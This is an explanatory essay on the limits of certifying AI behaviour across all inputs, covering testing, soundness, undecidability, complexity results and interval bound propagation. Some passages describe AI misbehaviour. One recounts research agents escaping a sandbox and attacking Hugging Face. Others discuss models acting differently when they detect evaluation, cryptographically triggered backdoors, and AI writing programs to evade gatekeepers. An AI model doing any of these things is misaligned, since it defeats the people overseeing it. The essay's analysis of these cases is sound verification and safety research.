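# The limits of certifying AI behaviour across all possible inputs

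## What it means to certify behaviour on every input

Certifying an AI system means declaring, on grounds that other people can check, that it behaves as it should within a stated range of situations. Most of the available grounds come from testing. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how systems behave and affect society, to inform decisions about their use. Anticipating is the hard part because a test records only what a system did, while a decision to release the system depends on what it will do with inputs nobody has tried.

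Suppose a customer-service chatbot must never reveal one customer's data to another. Its developer writes and runs 10,000 prompts, many of them meant to trick it, and finds no leak. This doesn't prove that an untested prompt won't cause one.

Passing 10,000 tests proves only that the system behaves correctly in those 10,000 cases. About the next input, the system is "assured of nothing", as Kang and Kim (2026) write in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. With some extra assumptions, the developer can still say something about the odds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists what any inference from tests to real use requires: enough tests to detect the failures that matter, test inputs that resemble those in actual use, and a pass that reflects a general property of the system rather than skill at those particular items. The 10,000 results cannot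 establish the resemblance or the general property, so those need separate arguments.

### Inputs, specifications and certificates

The input space of a system is the set of everything the system could be given. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 100,000, so there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The developer's 10,000 tests cover one part in 10^4996 of the prompts of that length. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave far too many to test. If each position had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10^1000 prompts, and an attacker can send gibberish anyway.

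*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the input and output spaces of capable systems "effectively unbounded" and concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. The qualifier "effectively" is needed because a model with a maximum input length has a finite input space, and checking all of it would give a proof. Kang and Kim make the same point about computers in general. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so checking them all is possible in principle but not in practice.

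Agents, which take actions through software tools and respond to the results, make the space of possible inputs even larger. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) contrasts them with static systems such as spam filters, which turn one input into one output and typically keep no memory of it. An agent's later actions depend on the results of its earlier ones. By the fiftieth step of booking a trip, a travel agent's input includes every web page it has read, every error message and every change it has made to the booking. If each of those 50 steps returned 1,000 tokens, there would be 10^250,000 possible histories. The tester also does not control the websites the agent reads.

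Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, model a system's response as depending on both the task and its context, which includes the standing instructions, the available tools and even formatting that is typical of a benchmark. The same question in a different context is therefore a different input. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on another. The simplest remedy is to count the random draw as part of the input. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to identify the version of the system and its operating context, such as the randomness setting, the tools and the token budget. Without those details, a reader cannot tell which inputs, or even which system, a result concerns.

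Testing can miss a sequence of actions that matters, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running agents, built on an unreleased research model, in a sealed-off test environment. Only the package registry, which supplies software packages, was connected to the internet, and the agents escaped through it. Some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but no test had covered the chain of several previously unknown vulnerabilities that the agents used, as Kang and Kim recount.

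Testing also needs a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour that counts as correct. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual formal version, a pair of conditions (Φ, Ψ). Φ picks out a set of inputs and Ψ describes acceptable outputs. A network N meets the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ(x). For an image classifier, Φ might cover every image whose pixel values are all within a small amount ε of those in a reference picture x₀, written ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and Ψ might require the label to stay the same. A verifier, a program that checks whether N meets the specification, either certifies the whole region or returns a counterexample.

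Correct behaviour is hard to specify for a chatbot with access to customer records. A computer can check the rule "No text from another customer's record appears in the reply", but a reply that paraphrases the record would pass. "Never reveal private information" covers paraphrases, but people can disagree about whether a given reply breaks it. A certificate only shows that the system meets its specification, so it doesn't rule out failures that the specification omits.

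A test runs the system on one input and checks the result against the specification. A certificate states that the system meets the specification within some stated scope, and writers disagree about what evidence it requires. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) reserves the word for a formal derivation of a statement about all inputs, so observations of finitely many inputs do not qualify. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates, for which an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of altered inputs, and the developer then uses statistical tools to verify that the system complies. Both usages are workable if the certificate states its scope and the strength of its evidence. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), for example, specifies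 that its reliability level is an average over queries from a stated distribution and guarantees nothing about any single query. It also specifies that a certificate computed on public benchmarks does not transfer to a real deployment without recalibration.

### Four different claims

Calling a system "tested and safe" can mean several things. In the notation used here, X is the input space and V(x) means "input x produces a violation". ∃ means "there is at least one", ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not".

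| Claim | With its quantifier | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A failure was found | ∃x in X: V(x) | A proof, or a complete check, that no input fails. A particular report also falls if the recorded output turns out not to violate the specification |
| No failure occurs in a stated region R (a bounded claim) | ∀x in R: ¬V(x) | One failing input inside R |
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate δ under a stated distribution D (a statistical claim) | P[V(x)] < δ, for x drawn from D | More failures in a random sample from D than a rate of δ could plausibly produce |
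| No failure occurs anywhere (a universal claim) | ∀x in X: ¬V(x) | One failing input anywhere |

One leaking prompt proves that the chatbot can leak. Logicians call such "there is" statements Σ₁ (sigma-one) and "for every" statements Π₁ (pi-one), provided that a computer can check each case in finite time. A single example, called a witness, is enough to prove a true Σ₁ statement, but a true Π₁ statement needs a proof that covers every case. Kang and Kim build their analysis on this asymmetry. The proof of a Π₁ statement may be a list of checked cases known to be complete, or a general argument, such as showing that the program starts in a safe state and that none of its steps can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

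The 10,000 passed tests prove a bounded claim, but only for the region consisting of those 10,000 prompts with the settings and random draws used in the tests. That region is of little practical interest. A bounded claim is useful when users' inputs fall within R and someone can show that they do.

Statistical claims allow for some failures. Suppose the developer claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts from ordinary customers cause a leak, and an auditor draws 10,000 such prompts at random. One leak would not refute the claim, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about ten. Thirty leaks would refute it for practical purposes, because the chance of seeing that many at the claimed rate is below one in a million. If a hacker obtains a leak with a carefully built prompt, that refutes the universal claim but not the statistical one, because D does not include hackers' prompts.

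If a universal claim about a system is true, every bounded or statistical claim about that system follows from it. Bounded or statistical claims do not imply the universal claim. For example, a service that has a failure rate of one in a billion and handles a billion prompts a day will still average one failure a day.

These distinctions also determine how well a claim holds up when the test itself proves unreliable. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider models that behave differently when the setting looks like an evaluation. A finding that such a model can do something still holds for the conditions in which it was observed, but a finding that it does so 5% of the time becomes doubtful, since the rate in real use may be quite different. Kaur separates capability from frequency in a similar way. A harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can produce it. When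 such outputs are rare, a test run without any is almost no evidence about whether the model can produce them, but it can provide good evidence about how often they occur, depending on the number of tests and the rate at issue.

### Soundness and completeness

A checking procedure can go wrong by passing what it should reject or by rejecting what it should pass. In *Soundness and Completeness*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer gives the example of a bank that lets fraudulent card payments through and then declines an honest customer's card at a hotel abroad. As a certifier of honest payments, the bank's check is sound if it never passes a fraudulent payment, and complete if it never declines an honest one. The bank could make its check sound by declining every card, or complete by accepting every card, but neither check would be useful.

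*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) applies the same two terms to neural network verifiers: a sound verifier is right whenever it declares that a property holds, and a complete one recognises every property that does hold. Many verifiers give up completeness to keep soundness. *FAME* (2026) describes how this happens in abstract interpretation, a family of verification methods. The verifier computes a range that is certain to contain every output the network could produce for a given input region. If the whole range is acceptable, the network is acceptable for that region. If the range is too wide, the verifier ends in a "don't know" state, even when all the network's actual outputs are acceptable.

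By contrast, a test suite with correct scoring is complete, because it never fails a system that meets the specification. It is still unsound as a certifier, because it passes any system whose failures all lie outside the chosen prompts. Adding another 10,000 prompts would not make it sound.

An analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true, according to a set of slides by Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens. The term can be confusing because it rules out different errors for different tools. A sound tool for reporting bugs raises no false alarms, while a sound tool for declaring programs correct misses no bugs. Running the same 10,000 prompts can therefore be a sound way to find bugs but an unsound way to certify a system, since it can miss failures on other prompts.

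### Dijkstra's remark and the black box

Programmers have known about this weakness of testing for more than half a century. "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs," the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a NATO conference on software engineering near Rome in October 1969. In the conference report, *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the line appears in the middle of a disagreement. Tony Hoare had called both exhaustive testing and testing by sampling ultimately futile, and suggested that tests should instead supply the base cases of an inductive proof. Alan Perlis thought that much of the complexity of programs was spurious and that well-chosen test cases, properly studied, would be enough.

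Perlis had a point, because one test per kind of input is enough if the program treats all inputs of that kind alike. But we can only learn that it does from the program's structure, not from the tests.

The better-known wording, that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...", comes from *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970), where it is a corollary to an argument about hardware. Dijkstra's university had acquired a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs of such integers, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, checking them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed it to get every one right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.

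The remark is too strong if taken literally. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Hardware is now fast enough to test the multiplier this way. At a billion checks a second, all 2^54 pairs take about seven months. No conceivable speed-up would make it possible to test 10^5000 prompts.

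Dijkstra concluded from the 10,000 years that engineers had to take the structure of a mechanism into account. Someone who treats it as a black box, and judges it by its outputs alone, can only test a sample of cases, and the sample may miss whole classes of critical ones. For an AI system, taking structure into account means white-box access to the code, the weights (the numbers set by training) and the internal activity while the model runs.

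Suppose a programmer hides a line in a chatbot's software that prints the entire customer database whenever a message contains a certain 20-character password. If the password uses letters and digits, there are about 7 × 10^35 candidates, so a tester who sends prompts will in practice never find it. A colleague who reads the source code could find the line in an afternoon. If the same behaviour were encoded in a neural network's weights, there would be no such line, and someone with white-box access could inspect all the billions of weights without understanding what they do.

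With access to a model's weights, a verifier can attempt a proof about a whole region of inputs. A researcher can also probe the model's internal activity on chosen inputs, which is still sampling but yields more information from each sample. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when unsafe behaviour depends on a context that testing rarely samples, evaluators limited to black-box queries can badly misjudge the risk, and that internal probing can overcome this limit. Researchers dispute how widely such impossibility results apply. Developers can examine their own models in full, but outside testers often get only a chat window or a programming interface, so they can only sample the model's behaviour.

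## Why tests and general procedures cannot settle every input

Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot distinguish two systems that agree on every input tried. If a finite set of tests leaves out some inputs, two systems can agree on every test and still differ on an untested input. For example, a second chatbot could work exactly like the customer-service chatbot that passed 10,000 prompts without a leak, except that it prints a customer's record when it receives one particular message outside those 10,000. Both chatbots pass every test, so a verdict based only on the tests must be the same for both. If the first chatbot never leaks, that verdict is wrong about one of them.

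*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that for any finite audit, there is a system that passes it but fails catastrophically on some untested input. The proof requires an input that the audit left out and an architecture flexible enough to represent a system that fails on that input while still passing the audit. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, since they can memorise arbitrary answers to a finite list of questions. The theorem does not show how likely such a system is, or whether ordinary training would ever produce one.

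### The threshold example

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, illustrates the argument with a system that can be checked by hand. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The desired output is always 1, and Agarwal counts a system as aligned if it gives that output on at least 95% of the range, which means that θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 passes because it outputs 1 on 96% of the range, while one with θ = 0.06 fails with 94%. Their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who only queries inputs outside that interval gets identical answers from both systems.

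More queries narrow the gap but do not close it. If the tester picks n inputs in advance, they divide the range into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has width 1/(n + 1) or more. Suppose the pass mark lies in the middle of that interval. Good systems with thresholds just below the mark then give the same answers to all n queries as bad systems with thresholds just above it. A sound tester must not pass the bad systems, so it must also reject the good ones, whose thresholds span a width of at least 1/(2(n + 1)). With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, that width is 0.05. If the pass mark is also 0.05, the tester rejects every good system. With 9,999 evenly spaced queries, the width falls to 0.00005.

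The bound is weaker than it looks because the pass mark in the proof is chosen after the queries. A tester who knows in advance that the pass mark is 0.05 can send the single input 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, and the only good system this tester rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Choosing each query based on the last answer also helps. Ten queries that each halve the remaining range narrow θ to an interval 1/1024 wide, whereas the bound for ten queries fixed in advance is 1/22. Because the pass mark is a percentage, random sampling also comes close to settling whether a system passes. Out of 10,000 random inputs, the system with θ = 0.04 outputs 0 about 400 times and the one with θ = 0.06 about 600 times.

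The single query and the halving work only because every system in this class switches from 0 to 1 exactly once. Nobody knows a comparable fact about language models. A chatbot's reply to one prompt puts no firm limit on its reply to another, so the example of the two chatbots represents the problem better than the example of the two thresholds.

### Rice's theorem and unlimited computation

A checker that reads a system's code doesn't have to rely on a sample of its behaviour, but Alan Turing found in 1936 that no procedure can tell from the code, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a procedure, D, existed. Then someone could write a program G that runs D on G's own code, loops forever if D predicts that G will stop, and stops if D predicts that G will loop. D would be wrong about G, so no such D exists.

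The same difficulty applies to safety checks. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must reject any program that would ever perform a forbidden action. A submitted program could run another computation and perform the forbidden action only once that computation stops. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a gatekeeper that always judged safety correctly would also solve the halting problem.

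Another program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and misbehaves if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is true. In Pérez-Acle's simulations this program passed tests of up to a million steps. A similar program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

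Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of programs that is semantic, meaning that it depends only on the program's input-output behaviour, and non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for all programs. One example is the property of never revealing another customer's data. A computer can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, because that property concerns the program's text and only requires counting.

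The proof assumes programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so it must repeat a state within 2^m steps and then loop. A checker can simulate it until then and give a correct verdict. A language model with finite numerical precision and a fixed context window, which caps the length of text it can take in, is limited in the same way, so whether it ever leaks is decidable in principle. Agarwal accepts this in a remark, and the paper applies Rice's theorem only to idealised versions of the transformer (the design behind most language models) that can carry out any computation.

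A question about a program's behaviour can be decidable and still take too long to answer in practice. Pérez-Acle gives programs a budget of T steps and proves that any checker that is always right needs roughly T steps on some short program. That program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict reached within the budget is wrong. For a machine with m bits of memory, T is 2^m. Pérez-Acle also built a program of this kind for each of eight checkers, including one that searched the code for the forbidden operation and one that simulated the program for half the budget. Only the checker that simulated the entire budget was correct about the program built to defeat it.

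### Why finite networks are hard to check

For deployed models, Agarwal relies on a result from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing which units are on and which are off reduces the network to a linear formula that is easy to check. The difficulty is that a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 on-off combinations, about 2 × 10^90.

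Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network breaks a linear condition somewhere in a bounded region. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Here, one run of the network can check whether a given input breaks the condition, but finding such an input may take an enormous search. On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning some problems in NP have no fast method, no algorithm for this task is both always right and always fast.

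Certifying a network means establishing that no such input exists. Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions of this kind. The proof turns each logical formula into a system that is safe exactly if the formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments. An assignment that makes the formula false is quick to check, but there is no known short proof, in general, that every assignment makes it true. This is the same asymmetry as between Σ₁ and Π₁ statements, except that here everything is finite and the obstacle is time.

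### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines the arguments from finite queries and from computation into a trilemma: no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A procedure is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Completeness here also requires the certificate to cover the whole input space.

A method can have any two of the three properties. Giving up tractability leaves exact solvers, which are right whenever they finish but may take exponential time. Agarwal considers them practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers and classifiers with bounded inputs. Giving up completeness leaves fast methods that prove a bounded claim about some region of inputs. According to Agarwal, ensuring that the region covers the inputs that will occur in use is harder than the proof itself.

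Without soundness, evaluators are left with the kinds of evidence that developers mostly use now, such as benchmark scores, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and reward scores from training. These methods apply to any system, and in principle the evaluator can bound the probability of passing a bad one. But the evaluator has to score systems with a stand-in for alignment, because nobody has a true measure to calibrate against. The crudest such method, like the bank that accepts every card, would declare every system aligned, even the threshold classifier with θ = 0.99.

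Agarwal gives two proofs that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable. One shows that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable, and the other that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. These results are logically equivalent, so either proof alone would establish the trilemma. Having two proofs matters because the one from finite queries has a gap.

### A verifier that can read the parameters

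Agarwal defines a verification procedure as something that takes the system itself as input. The proof then limits the procedure to queries and concludes that two systems with the same answers must receive the same verdict. That is true for a tester at a chat window but not for a procedure that has the system's parameters, because the parameters differ even when the answers agree. In the threshold example, the only parameter is θ, which is either 0.04 or 0.06. A procedure that reads θ can reach a verdict by comparing it with 0.05, without any queries.

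The same gap undermines Agarwal's claim that the two barriers are independent. Agarwal argues that the barrier from finite queries would remain even if P = NP and the computational barrier for ReLU networks disappeared. But if P = NP, there would be a fast procedure that takes a ReLU network's weights and correctly decides whether the network satisfies a linear condition throughout a bounded region. That procedure would be sound, complete and tractable for this task, even though the region contains infinitely many inputs.

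This objection narrows the trilemma but does not refute it. The argument from finite queries still holds for someone with only black-box access, except where there are shortcuts like those in the threshold example. If they have the weights, only the computational argument remains, and it depends on P ≠ NP and on requiring one procedure to handle every network in the class.

Having a model's weights is far from enough to understand them. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in fundamentally different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that standard testing cannot give assurance for widely deployed general systems, and that researchers need to understand how training data shapes the structure inside a model.

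### Hard for the class, easy for a member

Hardness results concern the worst case in a class of systems, so a class can be hard to check even when many of its members are easy. For example, if a chatbot answers every message with the shop's opening hours, a programmer can see from one line of code that it leaks no customer data. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about any particular program.

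Designers can build systems that are easy to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They also describe infinitely many provably aligned systems, all built from one finite set of operations proven to be aligned. They want alignment to come from the architecture, with a guarantee that the system always halts, rather than from checks on a finished model.

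Pérez-Acle makes a similar point about gatekeepers, who need only a checkable list that includes everything they must admit and nothing they must refuse, not a verdict on every program. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how often such caution excludes safe models, using small finite models and the crude rule of admitting only those that contain no forbidden operation at all. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

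Worst cases can also be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. Across all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical". Random strings of instructions are a poor model of AI systems, so the percentages do not carry over, but they show how little a worst-case theorem implies about ordinary cases. Network verifiers can also avoid the worst case in practice. The method of Katz and colleagues may in principle have to consider the on and off states of many units separately, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that this is often unnecessary. The original solver handled networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, despite the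 NP-completeness result.

Yao anticipates the objection that a bad worst case is acceptable when the average case is good. Programmers use the sorting method Quicksort, for example, because it is fast on average, even though its worst case is slow. Yao argues that advanced AI should not be given the same leeway, because a capable system with the wrong goals would search for the edge cases that break its constraints, it might behave well only while being tested, and a single failure could be irreversible.

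This reply conflates two worst cases. One is the worst input for a given system, which matters a great deal because attackers look for it, and is a good reason to want a universal claim instead of an average. The other is the worst system for a given checker, which is what the NP-completeness and undecidability results are about. It matters when something has shaped the system to defeat checking. Yao describes one way to do so, a backdoor whose trigger depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding it would mean breaking the cryptography. Another case would be an AI that writes programs to get past a known gatekeeper, and Pérez-Acle's theorems apply to it directly. The theorems do not settle how hard it is to check a model that nobody has tried to make opaque.

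### How the impossibility papers differ

Pérez-Acle lets the gatekeeper read the code and take unlimited time, so the objection about queries does not apply to it. It also distinguishes between rules that other papers treat alike. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program performs a forbidden action by running it until it does. Confidentiality, which Pérez-Acle defines as publishing the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds, is harder to check. If a run with one secret has so far published less than a run with the other, it may have stopped, which would reveal the secret, or it may be slow. No general procedure can confirm every leak of this kind, and none can confirm every program that is free of them. The same is true of the rule that every customer must eventually get an answer.

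For any sound set of checkable rules, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rules cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Sound rules cannot certify a program that would then misbehave, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the forbidden action. In the simulations, each such program was about 940 characters longer than the checker that failed to certify it.

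In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that keeping machines finite is not enough. The paper accepts that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take a great deal of computation. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. A finite structure can record a complete run of a program that stops, so such a list would solve the halting problem. The theorem counts against a guarantee meant to cover every size and configuration a system might grow into, but it does not apply to a model whose weights and context window stay fixed after release.

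Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for systems that rewrite themselves, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The paper concludes that only narrow systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a certificate. That conclusion is too strong if it excludes a system that accepts only changes that come with a proof of safety. Such a system would have to reject some harmless improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita treats that loss of generality as the trade-off.

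*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that for any checker there is a true statement about the space of prompts that the checker never confirms, and gives a version of this result for real systems with finite context windows. This proof also chooses the statement after fixing the checker, so a different checker might confirm it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds the case of systems that can tell an evaluation from real use.

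Yao makes the broadest claims, and one of them is wrong. The paper extends its coNP-completeness result to systems allowed a small failure rate, and claims that the barrier applies to a standard of one failure in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. But the extension covers only tolerances below the smallest non-zero failure rate the system could have. For a system with 100 yes-or-no inputs, all equally likely, that rate is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. One in a billion is far above this, and the gap grows with the number of inputs, so greater complexity puts the standard further outside the range the extension covers.

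| Work | What the checker may use | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Yao | Test results for the audit theorem, the whole system for coNP-completeness | A very flexible architecture, and no tolerance for failure on any input |
| Agarwal | Queries in one proof, the whole system in the other | Alignment defined over the full input space, and either P ≠ NP or unlimited computation |
| Santos-Grueiro | A finite behavioural evaluation | A system that can recognise evaluation |
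| *Robust AI Security and Alignment* | Any one checker, fixed beforehand | A truth chosen to suit that checker |
| Gumbau Mezquita | The system's full description | Unlimited computation, or a guarantee over all finite structures |
| Pérez-Acle | The program's code and unlimited time | Programs that can express any computation, with no time limit |

### What smoothness and simplicity buy

Test results support a conclusion about untested inputs only if some assumption connects them. Smoothness is one such assumption. Suppose a safety score must stay above zero for every x between 0 and 1, and an engineer knows that the score never changes by more than 10 units per unit of x. A hundred evenly spaced tests can put every x within 0.005 of a tested value, and the score changes by at most 0.05 over that distance. If all hundred scores are above 0.05, the score stays above zero across the whole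 range.

The engineer has then used a hundred tests to prove something about infinitely many inputs. The proof depends on the limit on how fast the score changes, which the engineer must establish from the system's structure. The number of tests needed also rises steeply as each input includes more numbers. At the same spacing, a system that takes two numbers instead of one needs 10,000 tests, and a system that takes ten needs 10^20. Smoothness is hard to define for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request.

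Simplicity is the other common assumption. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains a theorem from learning theory that puts numbers on it. Suppose a system follows one of |H| candidate rules, and an observer sees m examples of its behaviour, drawn independently from one distribution. The observer picks any candidate that fits all m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate will also be right about at least a share 1 − ε of new cases, provided that

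m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

The proof starts with a candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. The probability that it gets all m examples right is below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that any of them gets all m right is below |H|(1 − ε)^m, which the observer can make as small as they want by increasing m.

With a million candidates, an error rate (ε) of 1% and a 0.1% chance (δ) of being misled, about 2,070 examples are enough. If the candidates are all the settings of a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the same formula gives more than a trillion. In both cases the conclusion is statistical. Aaronson points out that no finite number of examples brings either ε or δ down to zero, and he regards the requirement that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples as the theorem's most serious drawback.

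In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a deeper difficulty, which he called the new riddle of induction. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Scorzato (2025) writes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that the data support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before the date.

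Goodman argued that the apparent simplicity of "green" as a hypothesis depends on vocabulary. In a language whose basic words include "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" needs the longer definition, which must mention a date. Aaronson answers that changing the basic words usually lengthens descriptions by a limited amount, which matters less as learning problems become more complex, but he does not think this solves the riddle. Scorzato restates the problem as why scientists accept some models for prediction and dismiss others that fit the same data, and identifies the acceptable ones with what scientists call the state of the art. No settled theory plays that role for the behaviour of language models in new situations.

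### Arvan's argument and the reply from science

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) applies the riddle to language models. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to do so only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. All evidence from before that date fits both rules. The date has since passed, but infinitely many rules with later dates still fit. Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably establish that a model is aligned by testing its behaviour or studying its internal workings, because both cover only a tiny part of the situations it could face.

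Infinitely many rivals can still have a low total probability. If we give the plain rule a probability of 90%, the first dated rival 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the rivals total 10%. How much probability we should give them depends on what training tends to produce, which we can't learn by counting the rules.

One objection is that the argument would undermine all of science. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, draws a parallel with gravity. Everything people have observed about gravity also fits theories in which it stops next year, but nobody takes those theories seriously. The objection works against anyone who says that finite evidence supports no prediction. Physicists have not proved their laws for every case either. They rely on theories that each explain many different observations, and on the assumption that the laws of nature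 do not change at arbitrary dates.

The second of these assumptions is much less safe for software than for physical laws. A free trial that stops working after 30 days follows a rule just like "grue", and a programmer can write it in one line. The forum question adds that a learning algorithm can have complicated, unintended effects on what a model does as its circumstances change. Developers also select models partly for doing well on tests, which favours any rule that passes them, including one that applies only during tests. Users, meanwhile, actively search for prompts that produce exceptions.

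However, engineers can examine a system's design as well as its behaviour. A commenter on the same page gives the example of Intel, which spent $475 million in 1994 recalling processors that made mistakes in division. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification, which proves a circuit correct from its design. By Arvan's reasoning, nobody could be sure of the divider either, since infinitely many faulty rules agree with any set of test divisions. The proof excludes those rules because it starts from the circuit's design. The commenter also mentions the programming language Rust, whose compiler rules out a whole class of memory errors before a program runs. But the commenter concedes that finding such a method for an AI that remains reliable once it surpasses human abilities is "a much taller order".

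## What mathematical proof can cover

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried because it is based on how a system computes its outputs. Suppose a shop's program works out a discount for each customer and, as its last step, returns either that figure or 20%, whichever is smaller. The smaller of two numbers can't be more than either of them, so no customer can get more than 20% off. This would be true even if a neural network worked out the discount.

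To prove something about the network itself, a verifier has to follow the computation inside it. The steps are simple, mostly multiplications, additions and ReLUs, and a verifier can apply them to a whole range of inputs at once.

### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant b, and usually applies a ReLU. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the largest possible sum takes uᵢ wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and lᵢ wherever it is negative:

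upper bound = Σ(wᵢ > 0) wᵢuᵢ + Σ(wᵢ < 0) wᵢlᵢ + b.

Swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the lower bound. A larger input to a ReLU never produces a smaller output, so the verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of the range.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and three neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

The output is y = 2h₃, and the specification requires y to stay below 3. In the first layer, x and −x both range from −1 to 1, so h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 1. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 2 for h₃, and doubling gives 0 to 4 for y.

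| Quantity | Interval bound | True range | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 2 |

The bound for h₃ is too wide because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. They are never both above zero, since x cannot be positive and negative at once. The next layer doubles the error. Since 4 is more than 3, the verifier cannot certify the network, although no input breaks the specification. The method takes only about as much compute as running the network twice, but in a deep network the excess can build up over dozens of layers.

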